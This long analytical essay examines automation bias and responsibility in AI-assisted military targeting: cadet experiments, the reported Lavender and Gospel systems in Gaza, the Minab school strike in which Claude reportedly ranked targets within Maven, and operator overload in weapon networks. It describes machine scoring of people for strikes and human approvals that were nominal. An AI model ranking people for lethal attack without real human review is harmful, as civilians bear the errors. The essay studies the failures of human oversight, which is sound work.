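In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). A guide showed how to tell them apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which the cadet could check against the guide, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it.

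The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians had all been to university and were 25 or younger. To look for automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

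Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they admit they cannot prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and the cadets' advantage remained, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of ability. The cadets were also volunteers from one country, answering three years later for a small amount of course credit.

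The paper also reports that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 trials. The paper's percentages for the cadets are based on 516 trials, almost the same number, so trials with agreement seem to have been left in. A cadet who chose correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept her choice would then count as having rejected good advice. Removing such trials could leave very little aversion.

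The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the testing claim as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

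Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a historical example of algorithm aversion, saying its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an airliner. The Navy's investigation does not support this. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew's displays showed it as "unknown, assumed enemy" and later "F-14". The crew overlooked data that contradicted their belief rather than rejecting a machine's advice.

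### Why the results differ

Greater scepticism among soldiers than civilians could explain only part of the difference, because the civilians in Kahn and colleagues' comparison group also followed wrong advice much less often than Holbrook and colleagues' participants. The two rates are measured differently, since Holbrook's includes only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while Kahn's seems to include all the AI's wrong advice. But even if only half of that advice contradicted the civilians' first answers, they would have switched in about 36% of the disagreements, well below Holbrook's 58% to 67%.

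A better explanation is that participants deferred when they could not check the answer. In Holbrook and colleagues' simulation, the symbol had vanished, so participants could only compare the robot's answer with their uncertain memory of the symbol. Kahn and colleagues' participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. In Israel, participants treated the machine's targets more like the analysts' targets when they had more information. Whether an officer accepts a bad recommendation might therefore depend on whether the console lets them check it.

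High stakes do not seem to make people distrust machines in general. Holbrook and colleagues' participants knew that children might die and still followed the robot in most disagreements. But they resisted more when its advice contradicted their judgement that the people were civilians, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant to accept the machine's targets when many civilians might be harmed. Both findings fit a reluctance to kill the wrong people. If that explanation is right, operators will be more sceptical of a machine's advice to strike than of its advice to hold fire, which is a reasonable bias when a mistaken strike is the worse error.

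Time pressure explains less of the deference to machines than one might expect. Holbrook and colleagues let participants think for as long as they liked once the image had reappeared, and these participants deferred most. The cadets at West Point had only seconds to identify an aircraft and mostly resisted wrong advice. Salatino and colleagues cut officers' time from 15 seconds to 4 and reported no effect on attacks. A deadline probably matters most when it prevents an operator from making a check that would have settled the question, as it did in a Patriot battery.

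The experiments also don't give participants long experience of a machine that is nearly always right, which could make operators in real service much less critical. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A participant who is new to a targeting system and knows that researchers are watching has more reason to be careful than an officer who has approved hundreds of its targets without hearing of a mistake, especially if nobody investigates the strikes afterwards. Experimenters can make the battlefield more lifelike, as Australian researchers did in 2024 with simulated decisions to shoot, but they cannot easily reproduce months of routine use.

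These results also don't cover failures to notice what a machine has missed. Kahn and colleagues could study only whether participants followed wrong advice, because those who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. Skitka's result concerned events that the aid had failed to report. Under management by exception, missing a problem may be more dangerous than following wrong advice. People who examine a proposal critically may still overlook a mistake that nobody has asked them about.

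### Blaming operators who could have refused

An officer who rejects some of a machine's targets shows that she can refuse, so if she then approves a strike on a crowded house, she cannot easily claim that the computer decided. The Israeli experiments therefore give more reason to blame operators than the usual picture of a human rubber stamp does. They also imply that explaining a recommendation can increase an operator's responsibility. An officer who sees only the recommendation may reasonably say that she had nothing to judge it by, but she cannot say this if she saw the sources behind it and approved the strike although they were plainly too weak.

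Holbrook and colleagues' participants had full control over the missile but knew very little about the targets. Their uncertainty excuses a wrong identification more than it excuses firing. Someone who cannot tell whether a building holds soldiers or children has a strong reason not to attack it, and a robot's unsupported advice barely weakens that reason. In a real war, though, whoever issued a robot that gave random advice would be more to blame than the operator, because testing it on a few cases with known answers would have revealed the fault.

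An operator is in the worst position when her superiors have vouched for the machine. A cadet who accepts wrong advice when the wing and tail are plainly visible could have known better. But if the tail is hidden and her commanders have told her that the system passed extensive tests, trusting it may be the most reasonable thing she can do, and the commanders must then answer for their assurance. Patriot crews were in a similar position, because they were trained to trust the system after tests had already shown that it misclassified objects. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's rules require operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the rules are at fault, even when the operators show no bias of their own.

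An error can be inexcusable even if most people make it, because most people could be careless in the same way. How often operators fail is better evidence about their working conditions than about their guilt. If trained and attentive operators usually accept bad advice from a particular console, an army that keeps using it can foresee the next wrongful death. An operator who had a clear view of the evidence and did not look at it is still at fault, even if many of her colleagues would have done the same.

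Participants in these experiments also lost nothing by refusing. A serving officer who keeps rejecting targets may slow an operation, annoy her commander and have to explain each refusal, while nobody asks her to explain an approval. The risk to her career is usually a poor excuse for approving a strike she believes is unlawful. It is a better excuse for not spending ten more minutes on a target that only looked a little odd, and a commander who punishes such delays shares the blame for what she misses.

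## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Israeli intelligence officers who worked on the bombing of Gaza in late 2023 describe conditions that no experiment has reproduced. They say they had lists of thousands of people to kill, superiors who shouted for more targets, and colleagues who had just lost friends. A system called Lavender proposed people as targets, and another called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings. Neither system fired weapons, and a human formally had to approve each strike, so both are decision-support systems, and the officers were in the loop.

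Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, describes the Gospel and relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military disputes much of what the officers said.

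### From phone records to a bombed house

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender finds people who resemble known militants. Its developers trained it on data about members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned their common features, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features that a similar machine could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

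The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its longest, the list had 37,000 names. A senior officer told Abraham that on days when commanders wanted more targets, the army lowered the threshold and more people counted as militants, at times including police and civil-defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. After that, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had picked someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when the man had entered his family's home, which the air force then bombed, usually at night. Sometimes the air force bombed the home when he was not there, because nobody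 had checked again before the strike.

In earlier wars, an officer preparing to bomb someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. Several people would discuss the target and a legal adviser would approve it, according to the Guardian's account of the same interviews, as summarised in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

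Checking that the target was male could catch few of the mistakes the officers knew about. Lavender sometimes marked policemen, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. A man in any of these groups would pass the check. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Rejecting the women leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people, which lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 8%.

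The 10% figure is uncertain. Abraham describes the sample in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas and in another as a test of membership in its armed wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a lawful target. An error rate measured at one threshold is also a poor guide to the rate at a lower one, where the machine flags people based on weaker resemblances. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it, but the true number could be much higher.

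### What the Israeli military admits and denies

The Israel Defense Forces published their fullest reply in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. According to the IDF (2024), the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. An operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of expected civilian harm. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence.

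In the table, "documented" means that the IDF has said so publicly.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects to analysts | Documented |
| Lavender links intelligence about suspected militants | Documented |
| The army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days | Documented |
| Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 and listed up to 37,000 | Reported by unnamed officers. The IDF denies having a kill list or using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
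| A sample showed 90% accuracy | Reported by unnamed officers |
| A reviewer spent 20 seconds on each target | Reported by one unnamed officer. The IDF says its rules require an independent examination |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Reported by two unnamed officers. The IDF denies assessing civilian harm by category |
| The army preferred to bomb suspects at home | Reported by unnamed officers. The IDF denies a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

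Much of the IDF's reply describes its rules. A rule that analysts must examine every suggestion does not show that they did so in October 2023, when their superiors wanted targets quickly. The IDF also makes factual claims, such as that an analyst "always" identifies the target. If that is true, the officers' account is wrong on a central point.

The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The commander said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. Both statements could be true if the army had since stopped using that system, or if the IDF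 meant something narrower by "predict" than ranking people by likeness.

The officers' account also has weaknesses, since outsiders cannot check who the officers are or how much of the process they saw, and someone else may have examined a target after they approved it. But several admitted to approving strikes with hardly a look, and they had little reason to invent something that reflects badly on them.

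### How many reviewers it would take

TRT World quotes the officer who gave each target 20 seconds as saying that he did "dozens of them every day". If he did sixty a day, they took him 20 minutes in total, and an eight-hour shift spent on them would have allowed eight minutes for each. The number of approvals therefore does not explain why he gave them so little time. He may have had other duties, or his superiors may not have wanted him to look for longer. Another of Abraham's sources said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

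The number of reviewers an army needs is the number of targets per day multiplied by the review time per target, divided by each reviewer's available time per day. The table uses an assumed seven hours of checking per reviewer per day. The first target rate is what Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli army's former chief of staff, said its AI-assisted target system produced in the 2021 Gaza war. The second is the average number of targets attacked per day in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, and the third is roughly the number the United States hit on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran.

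| Time per target | 100 targets a day | 429 a day | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 reviewer | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 11 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 62 | 143 |
| 2 hours | 29 | 123 | 286 |

At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved every target the Israeli army attacked in those five weeks. But spending two hours on each would have taken only 123 people, and Kochavi said the division the army had created in 2019 to produce targets with AI included "hundreds of officers and soldiers". Both staffing estimates are minimums, because the division had other work, rejected proposals also take time to check, and the IDF's procedure requires an officer and a commander to look at each target again. Models of operator capacity would give higher estimates because they also allow for waiting and switching between tasks.

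Even so, the army could probably have made time for a real review. A member of the division told +972 Magazine that there was no time to study a target in depth, but he also said that his superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

### Whether the approval was nominal

Critics argue that human approval is a formality at this pace and scale. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he had "zero added-value as a human".

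Shereshevsky doubts the usual explanation for such behaviour, automation bias, because the experiment with a replica targeting system found that Israeli personnel trusted the machine less than human analysts. That result is compatible with the officers' accounts from Gaza, because participants in the experiment decided for themselves how far to trust the software, whereas Abraham's sources said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's choice essentially as an order. An officer who doubted the software but obeyed would have approved the same names, even with a clearer screen.

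Some officers defended the system. The senior officer who described the lowered thresholds said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. A grieving soldier may want revenge, but the software replaced a process in which several people examined the evidence against each target, so it should be compared with that process.

Defenders also argue that policy on civilian deaths drove the outcome, and the investigations that made Lavender notorious contain good evidence for this. The army struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, before it had approved the wholesale use of Lavender's list. It classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings that the army bombs to put pressure on civilians, according to +972 Magazine's sources. Lavender marks people, not buildings, so it cannot explain those strikes.

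The target files also included an estimate of how many civilians each strike on a home would kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target if they expected the strike to kill five or fewer civilians. Two officers told Abraham that the army later raised the limit to 15 or 20 for a junior militant. If so, even a perfectly accurate list and a careful reviewer would not have prevented the deaths of families in those homes.

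Commanders could quickly decide to kill every member of Hamas's armed wing, but the old process could not have found tens of thousands of people. Abraham's sources say this is why the army turned to automation. The army would have had much less use for a machine-generated target list without this policy, but it also needed the software to carry the policy out so quickly.

### A larger supply of lawful targets

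Shereshevsky's main worry is that an army with machine-generated target lists can cause far more destruction without breaking any rule, even if every name on the list is correct. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armies have left many such targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all. Kochavi said the Israeli army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day. In work with Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that this increase erodes a "principle of restraint" in the law.

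Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, but the history of the Gaza wars gives it some support. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014, when it was attacking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 it attacked more than twice as many a day for five weeks and still had targets left. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. The comparison is imperfect because the army had also widened its definition of a target to include the lowest-ranking militants. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without such software would have done much less damage in such a deeply hostile war.

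Shereshevsky and Shany explore one remedy, a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes assisted by these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if it would kill more than a fixed number of civilians, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among even more civilians.

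Limiting the rule to strikes that software assists would also create two problems. The IDF already calls Lavender a database, and an army that wanted to avoid the stricter rule would describe its software the same way. If the software does help distinguish fighters from civilians, the rule would also give commanders a reason to switch it off. A limit on civilian deaths that applied to every strike would avoid both problems, though states would be less likely to accept it.

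### Extending human control to advice

Others want to extend the standard of meaningful human control, which campaigners developed for autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun give a strong reason to do so when they point out that hurried approval can in effect turn a support system into an autonomous weapon. If the officers' account is accurate, the men on Lavender's list had little more protection than if the software had launched the bombs itself, yet a standard limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender.

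It is hard to specify what an extended standard would require of an army, because the IDF's written procedure, with an analyst, an authorised officer and a commander, already looks like meaningful control. The standard would therefore have to cover what reviewers actually do. It could require that a reviewer see the evidence behind a proposal, have time to compare it with an independent source, and be free to refuse without penalty. Inspectors could check this from logs of how long a file was open and which sources the reviewer consulted. They could also insert proposals known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers approved.

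This need not cover every map and spreadsheet an army's staff use, as an army could object, if it applied only to software that proposes a particular person or object for attack. Shereshevsky's argument raises a stronger objection, that reviewers could exercise full control over each decision and still approve thousands of lawful strikes. Meaningful human control addresses mistaken and thoughtless approvals, but not the total amount of killing, which depends on policy.

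### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Its planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times also reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

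That day, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not published its report by mid-October. Accounts of the inquiry's findings come mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays Bloomberg's account that the school stood on land once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and that the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown a separating wall by about 2017 and a football field in 2018. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. The New York Times found that targeting officials had used images about seven years old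 that did not show the school. Since the football field was visible in 2018, either those images were older than reported or nobody recognised what they showed.

None of this shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point, and former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. A planner using the same database without AI could easily have made the same mistake.

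The investigators nevertheless counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to Bloomberg, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave them no such warning about the school. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was sound, they made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event. Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake.

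Officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look outside the database, since rereading the entry would have made a reviewer more confident in it. Checking a recent satellite image would have taken a few minutes and might have saved the children. The school also had its own website.

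A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes on the same day, one of them at Minab. The United States denies this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials considered the Pentagon's own inquiry nearly complete, but that advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold back the report until after the elections. Democrats then won both houses of Congress and, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*, plan to investigate the conduct of the war.

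### Reviewers, commanders and designers

If Abraham's sources are right, the reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each target knew that about one in ten was wrong, that his check would miss most of those, and that he was approving attacks on family homes. Not knowing which targets were mistakes therefore does not excuse him. The army did not require him to open the raw intelligence, but none of the officers said that it forbade him to, and an hour's work might have given him grounds to refuse. Pressure from his superiors reduces his blame but does not remove it.

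The commander who adopted the list and set the threshold deserves more blame. He had the result of the sample and could have raised the threshold or ordered a longer review, for which the army probably had enough staff. Unlike Heller's soldier, who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, this commander expected a certain proportion of his targets to be wrong. All armies accept some risk of error, including the Israeli army under its slower process, but this risk is hard to justify because he could have reduced it so easily. A court might still acquit him of attacking civilians because, as Bo points out, that crime requires direct intent.

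Sparrow excuses programmers when they could not predict what their machine would do, but Lavender's designers could predict its mistakes. A source who worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data. This made the machine more likely to pick out civilians. The designers are responsible for that choice. If they explained its effect to the commanders and the commanders used the list anyway, the commanders share the responsibility.

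The IDF's account leaves no responsibility gap. If an analyst examined the evidence for every target and a commander weighed the expected civilian deaths in every strike, then a commander can be asked to justify each strike. An army that makes this defense cannot later blame a wrongful strike on the software. If policy drove the outcome, most of the blame for the families killed belongs to whoever decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable to kill a junior militant, even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly.

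At Minab, the people who finalised the target may have had the least reason to doubt it, since their database and their images both supported the strike. Others had years to connect the two intelligence systems or chose to cut the staff who might have caught the error. Palantir's contract may settle its legal duties, but if its employees knew that officers were relying on Maven to catch old intelligence and did not correct them, the company shares the moral blame. Central Command could also have tested whether Maven caught old intelligence by giving it a few entries known to be out of date.

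## One operator and a network of weapons: the overload of data

The obvious remedy for the failure at Minab is to connect the separate intelligence systems, and armed forces want to connect groups of drones and missiles in the same way. Each weapon would share its video and the positions of the objects it tracks, and any of them could attack what another had found. The operator would have better information than a single weapon could give her, but far more of it than she could look at.

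### More weapons and more colleagues

In a network of n weapons, each can send data to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) possible links. Ten weapons have 90 links and two hundred have 39,800. A network doesn't have to use every link, but sharing data over even a few creates work. If twenty drones each report the same thirty vehicles, the network holds 600 reports, and software has to decide which describe the same vehicle. A mistake can put a nonexistent vehicle on the map or merge an ambulance with the truck in front of it. Combining tracks from just two warships may have caused confusion in the case of Flight 655.

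The operator sees the merged picture rather than the 600 reports. She also sees the contradictions that the software could not resolve and its requests for decisions. Both become more frequent as the network grows, even if the software is good.

An army can respond by adding operators, but they then have to coordinate. The number of pairs who may need to talk rises from one with two operators to 45 with ten. If each operator watches part of the area, a vehicle that crosses a boundary passes to someone who did not see what it was doing a minute earlier. Two operators may both send weapons after it, or each may leave it to the other. Adding people also does not guarantee more checks, as on the Vincennes, where two officers relied on one man's mistaken report.

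### Adams's prediction

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who had specialised in military intelligence, gave an early and influential warning about overload in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He predicted that weapons would become so fast, small and numerous, and battles so complex, that people could no longer direct them. Information systems would make this worse by producing more data than anyone could absorb in time to intervene. He thought this was probably unavoidable, whether or not anyone wanted it.

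The US Army War College's journal reprinted Adams's essay in 2011, and others have since repeated its argument. According to Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020), US strategists argue that the growth of sensor data and the speed of war make it nearly impossible for people to keep track of a battle. Fighting that once took days or weeks might take hours or minutes. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* discusses "hyperwar", in which humans may be almost absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It also quotes US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is not merely a mathematical computation, since recognising the problem takes experience.

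Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, thinks such predictions are exaggerated and notes that analysts made similar ones in the 1960s. The US Navy bought its F-4 Phantom fighters without a gun because missiles were supposed to make close combat obsolete, and then had to retrain its pilots for dogfights over Vietnam. Adams's prediction had not come true by 2025 either, when Bächle and Bareis, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, described weapons entirely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility.

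Adams was right about the pressure, but he treated speed and quantity as one problem when they have different remedies. Ten operators are no faster than one when a missile will arrive in eight seconds, but if two hundred drones each send a request every ten minutes, ten operators can spend ten times as long on each request as one could. When quantity is the problem, operators have too little time because somebody decided how many weapons each of them would supervise, and that decision can be changed.

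### How many weapons one person can supervise

Roboticists use a simple model, proposed by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in the early 2000s, to estimate how many robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich called this number the "fan-out". It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it before she can leave it alone again.

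Weapons per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a weapon can be left alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 weapons. While the first weapon works by itself for 60 seconds, she can attend to four others for 15 seconds each, and then has to return to the first, with no time left for anything else.

The model assumes that the operator turns to each weapon as soon as it needs her. In practice, weapons have to wait. She may be busy with another weapon, need time to remember what this one was doing, or not notice that it needs her. The simplest way to allow for this is to add the waiting time to the interaction time.

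| Waiting time per interaction | Calculation | Weapons per operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60/15 + 1 | 5 |
| 15 seconds | 60/30 + 1 | 3 |
| 45 seconds | 60/60 + 1 | 2 |

In a 2008 study of simulated drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for their operator reduced the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Under management by exception, operators rarely have to act, which should cause the fewest delays. But they are also slow to notice when they should act, and the predicted number still fell by 36%.

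The formula also makes it easy to justify assigning many weapons to one operator. If engineers make the weapon autonomous enough to work alone for ten minutes instead of one, the answer rises from 5 to 41, even though the operator is no better at supervising. The higher answer assumes someone's decision that the weapon can acceptably go unsupervised for ten minutes, which is a moral judgement when the weapon can kill.

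### Three seconds per question

Suppose that each weapon in a network of 200 needs permission before every attack and sends one request every ten minutes. A single operator then has three seconds for each request, much less than even the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each target in Gaza.

If a proper check takes 30 seconds, 200 checks take 6,000 seconds. Finishing them in ten minutes requires ten operators who never rest, look away or talk to each other. To keep operators busy no more than 70% of the time, the army needs fifteen.

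Even fifteen operators may not be enough, because queries do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each operator has her own queue, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait before each check of about 30 seconds with fifteen operators and about 150 seconds with eleven. In a real attack, many weapons may find targets at once, which would make the queues longer.

The danger of a queue depends on what the weapons do when the operator doesn't respond. If they need approval to attack, delays lead to missed targets. If they attack unless vetoed within ten seconds, as Patriot does, many will attack before anyone has looked at their queries, so the operator has a veto in name only. Her commander could have calculated this before the mission, so he cannot claim that the overload was unforeseeable.

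### What the trials measured

In 2024 the roboticist Julie Adams, with Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, published results from the final field exercise of OFFSET, a US Defense Department research programme on swarms. At a military training site built to resemble a town, one person commanded a swarm of about 100 ground and aerial robots. The researchers used an algorithm to estimate the commander's workload from physiological measurements. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams and her colleagues concluded that a single human can deploy such a swarm.

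The trial is impressive because it used real robots outdoors, often in difficult conditions. But the commander gave orders to groups of robots and did not have to judge whether each of a hundred proposed targets was a soldier or a civilian. Completing a mission is also weak evidence that the commander made good decisions during the minutes of overload. If a wrongful attack can happen in three seconds, many could happen in those few minutes.

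An older experiment, reported by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in 2007, came closer to weapons control. In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, which is where the figure of fifteen operators comes from.

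One person managed a hundred robots in the newer trial but struggled with sixteen missiles in the older one, because the missiles needed individual decisions while the robots could work out the details of a group order themselves. A claim that one person can control a hundred weapons therefore means little unless it is clear which decisions the operator makes. Neither trial tested whether participants could veto mistaken attacks at the pace a busy network would require, although the operator's responsibility would depend on that task.

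### What operators no longer see

Designers can reduce the operator's load without hiring more people, but only by showing her less or asking her less often.

Filtering software removes the data it classifies as irrelevant. An operator who sees ten alerts instead of a thousand can examine each properly, but she cannot correct the filter when it discards something relevant. If the filter is set to pass on only signs of enemy activity, she may never learn that a drone detected children near the target.

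Ranking keeps everything available, but in practice the operator works from the top and may not reach the rest. The order also hides how the software weighed different considerations. If the software puts the most valuable targets first, the doubtful ones may be near the bottom, and under management by exception the weapons would attack these without review.

Grouping targets lets the operator approve one attack on a convoy instead of twelve attacks on individual vehicles, but it hides the differences between the vehicles. If the software identifies each vehicle correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, all twelve identifications are correct only about 78% of the time. A display that gives the group a single label marked "98% confidence" would badly mislead the operator.

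Finally, the operator can approve a whole mission and leave the individual attacks to the weapons. She then makes only one decision and may have hours to do so, but she makes it before anyone knows what the weapons will find. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the instructions fixed before launch. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* noted in 2004 that swarms take human decision-makers even further out of the loop than other highly autonomous weapons do.

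Some filtering is unavoidable, and an operator who insisted on seeing everything would understand less. But a filter decides which objects a human will consider, so whoever sets it takes over part of the decision to attack. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise, shows how much of a moral decision this can be. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply it to a weapon that has to distinguish targets from objects that merely resemble them. The best threshold for calling something a target is

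β = (1 − P) / P × (value at stake if it is not a target) / (value at stake if it is)

Here P is the proportion of objects that really are targets. The value at stake in each case is the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one. The result, β, is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the object is a target than if it is not.

In Douer and Meyer's example, one object in five is a target, and the stakes for a non-target are two-thirds of those for a target. The threshold is then 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. If the army considers the stakes ten times as high for a non-target, perhaps because it may be a civilian car, the threshold rises to 40. The threshold also has to change with the surroundings, and with the original stakes it rises to 66 where only one object in a hundred is a target. If a technician leaves it at 2.7 there, false targets will overwhelm the operator.

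Choosing the setting β requires deciding how bad it is to kill a bystander compared with letting an enemy escape. The operator may know nothing about this choice. Her ignorance excuses her for errors that result from it, but ignorance does not excuse the officer who approved the setting, because that officer had time to consider it and could have asked what it meant.

### The human share of an outcome

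Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University wanted to quantify how much the human contributes when a machine supplies most of the information. They found earlier measures unsuitable. One of these, a formula by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to matter. Suppose any one of three officers can authorise a strike and all three do. For one officer's choice to matter, the other two would have had to refuse, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. If all three must approve, each could have stopped the strike alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. Douer and Meyer object that this formula applies to a known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over events that have not yet happened.

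Their own model, ResQu, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A decision that is equally likely to be "attack" or "hold" has an entropy of one bit, and a decision that is always the same has none. Let Y be the machine's advice and X the human's decision. The human share is

Share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator, H(X), is the uncertainty about the human's decision before the machine's advice is known. The numerator, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains once the advice is known. Her share is 0 if the advice fully determines her decision, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decision is independent of the advice. The numerator can also be calculated as H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about decision and advice together minus the uncertainty about the advice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, print H(X) instead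 of H(Y) there. This must be a slip, because the result would be the uncertainty about the advice once the decision is known.

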